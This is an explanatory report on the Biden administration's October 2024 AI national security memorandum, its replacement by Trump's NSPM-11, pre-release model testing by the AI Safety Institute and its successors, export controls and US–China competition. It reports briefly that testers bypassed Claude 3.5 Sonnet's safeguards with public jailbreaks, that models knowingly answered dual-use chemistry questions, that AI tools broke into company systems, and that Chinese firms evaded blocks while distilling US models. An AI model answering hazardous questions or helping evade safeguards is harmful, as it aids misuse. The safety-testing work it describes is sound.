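# The Biden Administration's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

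## What the memorandum was and how long it was in force

National Security Memorandum 25, or NSM-25, was a directive on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024. In it, Biden ordered the military, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments to adopt advanced AI quickly, protect American AI companies from foreign spies, and test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. The same day, the White House published a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security (the Framework), which limited what agencies could do with AI. President Donald Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026.

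The memorandum was in force for 589 days. Biden was president for only the first 88, so nearly all of its deadlines came due under a successor who had promised to revoke Biden's main order on AI.

### An order to agencies

A national security memorandum is a written order from a president to the executive branch. Congress does not vote on it. In *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), Randolph Moss, then acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, advised that a presidential directive has the same legal effect as an executive order, whatever it is called, and that it stays in force under a new president until that president changes or revokes it. The new president needs only to sign a document to do so.

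Section 8(c) of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any "right or benefit" that someone could assert against the United States in court. If an agency missed a deadline, a citizen or company could not sue over it under the memorandum, and it was up to the White House to object. Agencies also had to carry out the tasks with whatever money Congress gave them.

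NSM-25 also did not bind companies, and even the testing of new models depended on their developers' consent. The evening before publication, a reporter asked whether the administration would turn AI developers' voluntary safety promises into firm ones. A senior official answered, in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), that the emphasis was on "making commitments ourselves as a government".

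### What Biden asked for and what he signed

The memorandum originated in Executive Order 14110, Biden's general AI order of 30 October 2023. Section 4.8 of that order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the National Security Advisor (the president's chief security aide) and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to draft a memorandum on AI in military, intelligence and other national security systems. In particular, the draft had to guide agencies in adopting AI, with risk-management practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety, and it had to direct action against adversaries' use of AI.

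What Biden signed was broader. It covered visas for foreign engineers, permits for power lines to data centers, and a role for the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department. Section 4.8 had asked for none of these by name. Biden grouped the whole under three objectives:

- The United States must lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI.
- The government must harness powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards.
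- The government must keep building a stable international framework for governing AI, together with allies and partners.

In *The National Security Memo on AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Shaw (2025) counted more than 80 required tasks for agencies under these headings. The number is probably higher, because NSM-25 also had a classified annex. Officials told reporters that the annex dealt mainly with threats from adversaries. The annual reports that Biden required also had to cover each agency's tasks in the annex.

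The Framework was a separate document partly because that made it easier to amend. Only the president could change NSM-25, while changes to the Framework needed only the approval of the Deputies Committee, a group of second-ranking officials from the main security departments, which was also to review it periodically. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives this as one reason for the split. The two documents also differed in scope, since NSM-25 was mostly about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models near the cutting edge, while the Framework applied to every kind of AI that agencies used in national security systems. The deputies could fill in and revise the Framework's details, but Biden listed in NSM-25 the topics that it and any successor had to cover,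 from prohibited uses to whistleblower protection.

### Sullivan at the War College

Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Advisor, announced the memorandum to an audience from the National War College in Washington on the day Biden signed it, twelve days before the presidential election. The audience was a sensible choice because career officers would still be in their jobs whoever won.

In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) called NSM-25 the country's "first-ever strategy" for using AI, and managing its risks, in national security. He recalled that Dwight Eisenhower had proposed the college just after the Second World War as a place to develop doctrine rather than follow it, and asked the officers to do the same for AI. He then compared AI with electrification, nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet, and said it differed from them in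 three ways. It was moving faster. Experts disagreed sharply about where it was going, with some expecting exponential growth within the decade and others a plateau, and the government had to prepare for both. And private companies were leading its development, whereas public money and public research had driven nuclear physics and space exploration.

Officials told CSIS that early strategy papers on nuclear and space technologies had directly inspired NSM-25. CSIS cites NSC-68 as an example, the 1950 paper that recommended a massive buildup of nuclear and conventional arms against the Soviet Union. It concedes that the analogy is imperfect because Biden was not proposing an arms buildup.

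Sullivan's third difference seems the more serious problem for the analogy. In 1950 the government owned the weapons it was planning to build, but in 2024 it owned none of the leading AI models. Much of NSM-25 therefore consists of instructions to buy, share information, speed up paperwork and ask developers for cooperation. Sullivan also had to ask Congress for research money, because a memorandum cannot provide it.

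### The calendar

Biden set deadlines, counted in days from signing, for thirty of the tasks in the public text. The others were ongoing duties or had no deadline.

| Days | Due date | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 November 2024 | 1 | Defense and intelligence officials form a working group on buying AI |
| 45 | 8 December 2024 | 1 | Agencies' chief AI officers form a coordination group |
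| 90 | 22 January 2025 | 3 | White House and intelligence staff review intelligence priorities |
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | 4 | State Department writes a strategy on international AI norms |
| 150 | 23 March 2025 | 2 | Minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | 10 | Departments issue their own rules on AI risk |
| 210 | 22 May 2025 | 2 | Working group proposes changes to federal purchasing rules |
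| 240 | 21 June 2025 | 1 | Agencies support the use of AI for biosecurity |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | 4 | Seven agency heads report to the president on all their tasks |
| 365 | 24 October 2025 | 1 | Coordination group reports on shared AI systems |
| 540 | 17 April 2026 | 1 | Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025, 88 days after he issued NSM-25. Only two of the memorandum's thirty deadlines fell within his term, and both were for setting up a committee. The 90-day deadlines fell two days after he left office. The American Institute of Physics pointed out in its coverage that most of the deadlines would come after Biden left, which put much of the work at the next administration's discretion.

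This was partly because the memorandum was late. The draft was due on 26 July 2024, and Biden signed 90 days later. If he had signed on the due date, eleven of the thirty deadlines would have moved into his term, though the large batch at 180 days would still have fallen just outside it.

The last of the thirty first-time deadlines passed seven weeks before Trump's repeal, so the only deadlines the repeal cancelled were recurring ones, mainly for the progress reports that Biden had wanted every year for at least five years.

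### Sixteen months under Trump

On the first day of his new term, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and 77 other Biden actions in *Executive Order 14148* (2025). NSM-25 was not among them, but Trump told the new National Security Advisor to review every national security memorandum from the Biden years and recommend within 45 days, by 6 March 2025, which ones to rescind.

A second review followed three days later. Executive Order 14179, in the Federal Register (2025), directed three White House advisers to "immediately" review everything agencies had done under the revoked Executive Order 14110, and agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American "AI dominance". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* concluded that the review also covered NSM-25, since the revoked order had required the memorandum. Its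 experts said Trump could keep most of the Biden policies and remove the burdensome parts, repeal them and start afresh, or repeal them without replacing them. They also described the review as lasting 180 days, but the order set that limit for writing an AI action plan and gave the review no end date.

Meanwhile, other documents that NSM-25 relied on were losing force. Its definitions came partly from Executive Order 14110, which was no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025) then revoked the earlier Biden memorandum that set the procedure for approving the Framework. That revocation probably mattered less than it sounds, because Biden had provided for "any successor process" and Trump kept a Deputies Committee.

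None of this ended NSM-25. In April 2025, the law firm WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration's AI Regulatory Approach* reminded clients that Trump had not rescinded the memorandum and that it remained in effect. Its legal status does not show how hard agencies were working on the tasks. As Shaw had observed in January, a president can also informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out a directive, without issuing a public document.

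Trump formally ended NSM-25 with NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and associated guidance. Trump's stated reasons were that previous administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", let the government become dependent on single vendors, and made it hard for the military to get the most advanced technology. NSPM-11 does not list the associated guidance, but that guidance presumably includes the Framework and the rules that departments were supposed to write under it.

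### How the forecast held up

In the month of the inauguration, Shaw published a topic-by-topic analysis of what Trump would cut, keep or expand in NSM-25. It was largely right about what Trump would want but less accurate about how much of the document would be left.

Shaw predicted most firmly that the provisions on bias and discrimination would be removed first. They were removed, but at the same time as the rest. Biden had listed discrimination among nine kinds of risk that agency heads must manage. NSPM-11 has no such list, and the only bias it mentions is "ideological bias", which agencies must not build into AI. Shaw also expected the programs for recruiting and training AI specialists to survive in some form, and was unsure about the provisions on skilled immigration. Trump ordered new hiring efforts, a training curriculum and a reserve of outside experts, but included nothing on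 visas.

Shaw predicted that Trump would continue the existing approach to foreign threats, probably while naming China openly. Trump did order more intelligence work on foreign AI and more help for American developers in securing their technology, but neither NSPM-11 nor NSM-25 names China. Shaw also thought Trump would keep or expand the push for power plants and data centers but drop the preference for clean energy. NSPM-11 matches that prediction less closely, because on infrastructure it covers only computing for the security agencies and does not address permits or the electricity supply.

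Shaw was least certain about the provisions on testing and risk management. Shaw reasoned that they might last because they put no duties on companies and because Trump's own orders of 2019 and 2020 had treated trustworthy AI as an aid to adoption. But if the case for deregulation won, they might be dropped, possibly along with the whole memorandum. Both predictions were partly right, since Trump kept the idea of testing AI that the security agencies use but dropped the assignments to the AI Safety Institute. NSPM-11 is not addressed to the Commerce Department.

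Shaw had also briefly mentioned that the new administration might find it easier to repeal the entire document and replace pieces of it than to pick out the parts it disliked. Trump did this about sixteen months after taking office. The forecast did not include two of the larger changes. First, Trump dropped Biden's third objective, international norms for AI, and asked the State Department only for a strategy to work with allies against foreign AI threats. Second, he ordered the security agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against NSPM-11's policies, and to make sure that no supplier can switch off or degrade an AI system the military depends on. Like NSM-25, NSPM-11 does not regulate AI developers directly.

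## The AI Safety Institute and the testing of frontier models

Biden gave most of the work of testing new AI models to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In its fact sheet on NSM-25, the White House called AISI American industry's "primary port of contact" in the government, but section 3.3(c) of the memorandum gave it that role only for arranging voluntary tests of frontier models, not for matters such as export licenses or military contracts. The tests would assess models' "safety, security, and trustworthiness" before and after their public release.

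Section 3.3(d) narrowed AISI's role further by excluding it from judging whether an AI system suited the government's own national security work. The agency that wanted to use the system made that judgment. Agencies could also test any system before buying it, whether or not it had been released. AISI might therefore test an unreleased model for its potential to help terrorists while the Air Force tested the same model for use in flight planning.

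### Who tests what

Biden divided the testing by type of risk and by whether the testers needed secret information.

| Question | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help with cyberattacks? | AISI | National Security Agency (NSA), which had to be ready by 21 February 2025 |
| Can it help make biological or chemical weapons? | AISI | Roadmap due by 22 May 2025, Energy Department pilot project by 21 July 2025 |
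| Can it help with nuclear or radiological weapons? | Energy Department | Energy Department, which was to seek to be ready by 21 February 2025 |
| Can it act autonomously in harmful ways? | AISI | No agency named |
| Is it fit for an agency's own security work? | The agency concerned | The agency concerned |

The Energy Department has a role in nuclear testing of models largely because the necessary information is secret. A tester cannot tell whether a model has described a workable nuclear weapon without knowing what one looks like, and the department holds that information. Biden gave the department 30 days from receiving a model to finish its initial evaluation. It had to test the model as delivered and, where appropriate, a version with extra training that might make it more capable, since a hostile user could also train it further.

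Classified biological and chemical testing was the least developed part. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and AISI first had to write a plan for it, including safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development.

By 22 April 2025, AISI had to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release, issue guidance to developers on measuring and managing risks, and develop or recommend benchmarks (standardized tests) for abilities such as mathematics, coding and general reasoning. From July 2025 it also had to report to the president at least once a year on what its assessments found, whether it had thought any fixes necessary, and how good the testing methods were. Any agency that ran or paid for safety tests of AI had to send AISI the results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, including results from tests AISI could not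 run itself.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer offers AISI a model in March 2025 that it plans to release in May, and AISI finds that the model substantially helps untrained people produce a dangerous pathogen.

AISI must tell the developer, the National Security Advisor and, as appropriate, other agencies about the danger before the model's release, and pass on any fixes it thinks suitable. For example, it could suggest stronger safeguards against biology questions, another round of tests, or release only to vetted laboratories. The memorandum does not limit what AISI can recommend. If the Energy Department or the NSA found the danger instead, the government would still normally communicate with the developer through AISI, so that the company did not get conflicting advice from several agencies.

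If the developer disagrees and releases the model in May anyway, nothing in NSM-25 lets AISI stop it. AISI can include the episode in its annual report, but the president would need to find legal power outside the memorandum to act against the company. AISI's position is even weaker if the developer never offers the model for testing, because the duty to test was "subject to private sector cooperation". If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and test it, including AISI, but too late to prevent the release.

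### The joint tests of 2024

AISI and the UK AI Safety Institute published two joint reports on models they had tested before release, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1.

The institutes tested Sonnet in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Staff first ran a practice set of tasks, fixed whatever was holding the model back, and then ran the full set. In many of the tasks the model worked as an agent. It received a goal and a list of software tools, proposed a command, saw the result of running it in a sealed-off computer environment, and repeated this until it succeeded or ran out of steps. The o1 test used much the same method but did not cover safeguards.

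These are the main scores from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and from the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024):

| Model | Test | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Sonnet | Hacking, "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Sonnet | Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% |
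| Sonnet | Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| Sonnet | General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |
| o1 | 40 public hacking challenges, ten tries each (US) | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | Hacking, "technical non-expert" level (UK) | 79% | 90% |
| o1 | Hacking, "apprentice" level (UK) | 46% | 46% |

Most of these gaps are small. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 American hacking challenges (32.5%), and the best comparison model solved 14. Even o1's ten-point lead is a difference of only four challenges, and the standard error on a set of 40 is about eight points. The scores are decent evidence that neither model was far more capable than models already on the market, which is probably the most useful thing a short pre-release test can establish.

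The biology results were less reassuring. AISI tested Sonnet on part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. On its own, Sonnet scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. But with bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

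Both institutes also bypassed Sonnet's safeguards. AISI did so in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The institutes noted that other models had the same weakness and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse. Anthropic received their initial findings before the release and was free to go ahead, which it did on 22 October 2024.

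In the full Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to take the results as evidence that any system was safe or suitable for release. They had tested for a limited time and spent far less on each task than a human would cost, so the scores may understate what a determined user could achieve. For the o1 test, OpenAI supplied an early version that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one and had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers worked around the tool and formatting problems but said a better-tuned version might score higher.

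### Which tests counted

The Sonnet test came before the memorandum and was not a response to it, although the institutes published their findings afterwards, on 19 November 2024. They had shared initial findings with Anthropic before the model's release on 22 October, two days before Biden signed NSM-25. AISI was already testing models under agreements with developers, so on this point Biden made an existing arrangement official.

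Of the two tests, only the o1 test can count toward the pair due by 22 April 2025. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, 42 days after the signing. The test covered cyberattacks, biology and the automation of AI development, which was most of what Biden had asked for, but the institutes had no separate category for a model carrying out malicious acts on its own. Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also read transcripts of the hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were, which was the sort of cooperation between agencies that Biden wanted.

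NIST lists no other report on a pre-release test from before the deadline, but AISI may still have met its target. Biden did not require it to publish results, so it may well have tested a second model and told only the developer and the White House. He had also asked AISI only to "pursue" the tests, so a serious attempt would arguably have been enough.

AISI released a second public draft of its guidelines for developers in January 2025, but NIST lists no final version. Later, under Trump, NIST published more general advice on evaluating models. The annual reports and the Energy Department's assessments of nuclear risk were for the president, so they may have been written even though they are not public.

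### Voluntary or compulsory

Biden had already required some AI companies to report to the government. In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defense, to have the Commerce Department collect reports from companies training models with more than a certain amount of computing power. The companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of their own safety tests. They did not have to let the government test their models or get permission to release them. When Trump revoked the order, he removed the reporting requirement that had accompanied the memorandum's voluntary system.

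The best argument for a voluntary system is that a president could not lawfully have set up much else. Just Security, a legal journal, wrote in 2026 about a later Trump order that a rule requiring approval before release needs an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block a president who tried to impose one without it. The same reasoning applies to Biden. There was also a technical reason for caution, because a license requires a standard for passing, and in 2024 the two institutes said their tests could not show whether a model was safe to release.

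One objection to voluntary testing is that the developer decides whether to take part, when to hand over the model and which version to provide. The o1 test shows that this matters even when the company cooperates. A voluntary system also yields the least information about the developers who take the fewest precautions, since they have the least reason to volunteer. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) argues more generally that the country needs evidence others can verify, rather than faith in institutions, before it accepts the outputs of such important systems.

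The strength of the objection depends on how companies respond to a bad result. The 2024 tests cannot show this, because neither report concluded that a model was too dangerous to release. A voluntary system was probably still the right choice in 2024, since the government needed practice at testing before it could sensibly enforce anything. That argument gets weaker as the tests improve and the models become more dangerous.

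### From AISI to CAISSI

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce described the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". FedScoop, a news site on government technology, judged the center's main role more or less the same. In slides from that month, NIST (2025) still called the center the "primary point of contact", now for joint research with industry as well as testing.

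On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of an era of "super intelligence". CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

According to NIST's page for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the center still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The page does not list two of the topics in Biden's memorandum, models acting autonomously and risks to civil rights such as discrimination. It instead lists assessments of foreign systems, including searches for hidden backdoors, and a duty to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

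The published work has shifted in the same direction. Several of the model assessments NIST has listed since the first renaming are of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of Z.ai's GLM-5, whose weights are public. CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, evaluate AI during purchasing, and signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. In December 2026 CAISSI was taking comments on draft advice for measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

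Its most substantial recent test came from a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The two announced their agreement in February 2025, before AISI was renamed, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the partnership produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions that could serve harmless or harmful ends. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. It tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best model scored roughly 67%. Scale's research lead was most surprised that models often recognized a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. They were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

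### The security agencies take over cyber testing

Trump set up a separate system for hacking, the AI risk that worried his administration most. Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which he signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The public release may come later. The agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but NIST has no decision-making role. Trump also specified that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

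Three days later he replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11. In it, the White House told the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national security AI by 3 October 2026, and asked for plans for a test range, if Congress funded it. The White House also ordered partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology. These partnerships may include joint exercises that attack AI systems to find weaknesses.

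*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents two former officials' differing views of how Trump's policy compares with Biden's. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that Biden had sent frontier model testing through a civilian standards body and that Trump was bringing it in-house. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change in policy for the security agencies.

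Horowitz seems closer to the truth about the AI that these agencies use themselves, because Biden had also left the agencies to test it. Nguyen's description fits cyber risk better, because the NSA now decides which unreleased models deserve attention. Neither of Trump's June documents assigns anyone to test unreleased models for biological or chemical dangers. CAISI still does unclassified work on these dangers, but under the Commerce Department's description of its job, since the presidential memorandum that gave AISI that task is no longer in force.

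### Export controls in place of a license

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump disclaimed licensing, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. These controls can also apply to foreign citizens inside the United States, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to shut a model off for everyone. Both models were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

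OpenAI came under pressure next. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first give its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. According to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence company RANE, OpenAI called this the best way to work with the administration toward wider access but objected to such vetting becoming the long-term norm.

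Critics on the right and left reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the voluntary program was really an involuntary system of pre-approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects mainly to the process. It accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, as Anthropic itself had argued, but considers an arbitrary decision after the fact the worst form of licensing.

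The episode also changes the worked example above. Under NSM-25, a developer that ignored a warning from AISI in 2025 could have expected nothing worse than a bad report. The Commerce Department already had export powers, but by 2026 developers knew it was willing to use them against a finished model. That gives companies a strong reason to cooperate with testers. It may also make them more careful about what they volunteer, since CAISI is part of the department that took Anthropic's models off the market.

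The administration finished the details of its voluntary cyber tests by 3 August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. A White House official would not immediately say what the tests measured or how the government would report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

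## Competition with China

The public text of NSM-25 never names China, referring instead to "competitors", "strategic competitors" and "foreign states". The White House fact sheet mentions China only once, as a co-sponsor of a United Nations resolution on AI. On a press call the evening before publication, however, White House officials gave China as their example of a rival that might surprise the United States, and Sullivan discussed the "PRC" at some length the next day.

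Analysts read the memorandum as a strategy for competing with China. CSIS argued that China is by far the most formidable competitor for leadership in AI, and that most of the document explains how to outcompete it. In *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of reactions from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hanna Dohmen wrote that competition with China "looms large as a backdrop". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cited experts who feared that Washington could use the memorandum to obstruct global cooperation on AI.

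Biden arguably should have named China in the public text if it was the main concern. Shaw expected the Trump team to raise this objection, and it has some merit, because a strategy that does not rank rivals gives officials little help in dividing their effort among them. An intelligence manager reading only the public text could not tell whether to assign more analysts to China or to Russia. The omission probably did little harm in practice, though, because Biden could name rivals in the classified annex, and the general wording also covered other thieves and Chinese buyers working through third countries.

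### Why the lead needed defending

Biden's argument had five steps:

1. AI will probably keep improving. Algorithms, chips, investment and training data were all still growing or getting better, and Biden saw little sign of a slowdown.
2. Further progress depends on skilled people, advanced chips and the electricity to run them.
3. The United States is ahead. Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, credited the lead to innovative companies, talent, chip design, flexible capital and abundant computing power.
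4. The country could lose its lead through neglect or theft. Competitors might soon spend more than American developers could match without government support, and foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to take what those developers had made.
5. Losing the lead would harm American security and weaken human rights and democratic norms abroad.

Biden concluded that the government had to help the industry grow and also guard it. These were the main measures in the White House text:

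| What the lead needs | What Biden ordered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled immigrants | Use all legal powers to bring in AI and chip experts; start looking for ways to speed up visas by 22 January 2025 | Only Congress can add green cards |
| Data centers and power | The White House chief of staff's office coordinates faster permits for data centers, clean energy, power lines and fiber | Congress, states and localities hold much of the authority |
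| Secure supply chains | Intelligence officials list the critical points and how foreign actors could disrupt them, by 22 April 2025 | Much of the chain runs through other countries |
| Protected secrets | Reviewers of foreign investment consider whether a deal exposes AI know-how | They see only deals within their jurisdiction |
| Help from allies | The Defense Department studies joint development and shared use of AI, by 23 March 2025 | A study, with no program attached |

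Infrastructure was the largest problem in physical terms. Sullivan said the country needed to add "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years. According to CSIS, the country had about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity, so even 200 more would have increased it by about a sixth. Biden could not order anyone to build that, and CSIS took his use of the word "coordinate" as an admission that he could do little more than persuade.

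The investment measure would apply, for example, if a foreign fund offered to buy a tenth of an American AI company and wanted a seat on its board. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews such deals for security risks, would now consider whether the seat gave the fund access to training methods, algorithmic improvements or hardware advances. Shaw thought the committee would block more AI deals as a result.

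Biden added no new export controls on chips in the memorandum. In October 2022, he had already restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. An official on the press call said the memorandum stressed keeping such controls and adapting them as buyers found ways around them. CSIS saw the memorandum as useful in diplomacy too. In 2022, the administration had justified the controls mainly by citing the Chinese military's use of chips, especially for weapons of mass destruction, and some allies thought this was an incomplete reason for reversing 25 years of trade policy. In the memorandum, Biden gave them a fuller reason by saying that he considered leadership in frontier AI strategically critical in itself.

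### Weak points in the argument

The first of the five steps has held up best. If AI had plateaued, as some experts expected in 2024, the Commerce Department would have had little reason to force Anthropic's models off the market in 2026.

The claim that the American lead brings security is much weaker. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024) collects comments on the memorandum by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. In it, Paul Scharre argued that if the best American laboratories were only 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, while the Pentagon was 5 to 10 years behind the private sector in adopting AI, then the lead "doesn't amount to much". His comparison leaves out how far the Chinese military trails Chinese companies. If the Chinese military adopts AI as slowly as the Pentagon, the American military keeps an advantage of 18 to 24 months, but if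 it adopts AI two years faster, that advantage disappears. Biden partly addressed slow adoption by ordering agencies to adopt AI quickly, and Sullivan said that a country could have the best team but lose because it never "put it on the field".

It is also unclear whether frontier models matter most in a war. Sam Bresnick of CSET pointed out that their military uses, for instance in logistics and decision-making, were largely unproven, and that NSM-25 did not address the smaller models that run on drones. He still thought it worth worrying that China might use AI to speed up decisions in battle. The Chinese army's centralized command culture may slow those decisions, and some Chinese experts hope that AI can make up for this.

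Some of the measures also worked against each other. Sam Howell of CNAS wrote that Chinese efforts to steal chip secrets had intensified after the export controls, since a country that cannot buy a technology has more reason to steal it. Her colleague Geoffrey Gertz warned that controls on who may import chips were pushing other countries to build their own "sovereign AI", which complicates a strategy that depends on allies. Biden also wanted to admit foreign experts quickly while guarding against insiders who steal secrets, but he did not define "appropriate vetting". The public text does not set the priorities needed to resolve these conflicts, though none of them makes the strategy unworkable.

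### Was spying on AI companies a top priority?

In the fact sheet, the White House claimed that NSM-25 made collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against the American AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority". Sullivan made nearly the same claim in his speech and said this priority would bring more staff and money.

The public text, in section 3.2(b)(i), is weaker. Biden gave National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help identify threats to American AI, but the recommendations still had to be accepted. Shaw expected the White House to finish the review before Trump's inauguration.

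The fact sheet also promised that agencies would give AI developers timely warnings about hackers and spies. The nearest equivalent in the public text is a general policy of providing "appropriate Government assistance" where necessary. The classified annex may contain firmer orders on both subjects, which would make the fact sheet accurate, but the public record doesn't show whether it does. If it doesn't, the White House described a review as if it had already reached its conclusion.

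### What counts as a critical technical artifact

NSM-25 introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for the information most worth stealing from AI developers. This information is usually specific to one model or a family of models, and would "substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using the model's capabilities" if someone other than the developer had it. Biden gave model weights as the main example and said that training data and code sometimes qualify too. He defined the term by the effect of having the information so that it could cover whatever future AI systems depend on.

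Model weights clearly fall under the memorandum's term "critical technical artifacts". Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but a thief who copies the finished weights needs only enough hardware to run them. Janet Egan of CNAS wrote that such a theft would make the American lead in computing power "moot", and doubted that data centers could fully keep out a capable foreign state on their own. She welcomed the term because she thought it also covered algorithms. The memorandum's text suggests a narrower meaning, because its instruction on foreign investment lists algorithmic improvements and critical technical artifacts separately.

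Distillation is harder to classify. A developer sends a stronger model a great many questions, records the answers and, if possible, the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to imitate them. It does this without accessing the stronger model's weights. A single answer is worth almost nothing to a competitor, but several million, chosen to cover difficult reasoning and programming, might save it a great deal of research, so the collection as a whole seems to meet Biden's definition.

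But classifying it this way would have changed little. The only specific order in the public text that mentions critical technical artifacts is the one on foreign investment, and a company can distill a model by posing as a customer, without investing in anything. Biden had planned for spies, corrupt insiders and investors, but distillation gave competitors another way to get the technology, through the product that American companies were selling.

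### The accusations against six Chinese companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may help explain why the activity was hard to distinguish from ordinary heavy use.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly accused six companies of distilling American models: those three, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies allege that DeepSeek had run organized campaigns against four American model families since late 2024, and that Z.AI had extracted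 billions of tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The companies allegedly disguised their requests with fake accounts and resellers, and switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data gained through distillation.

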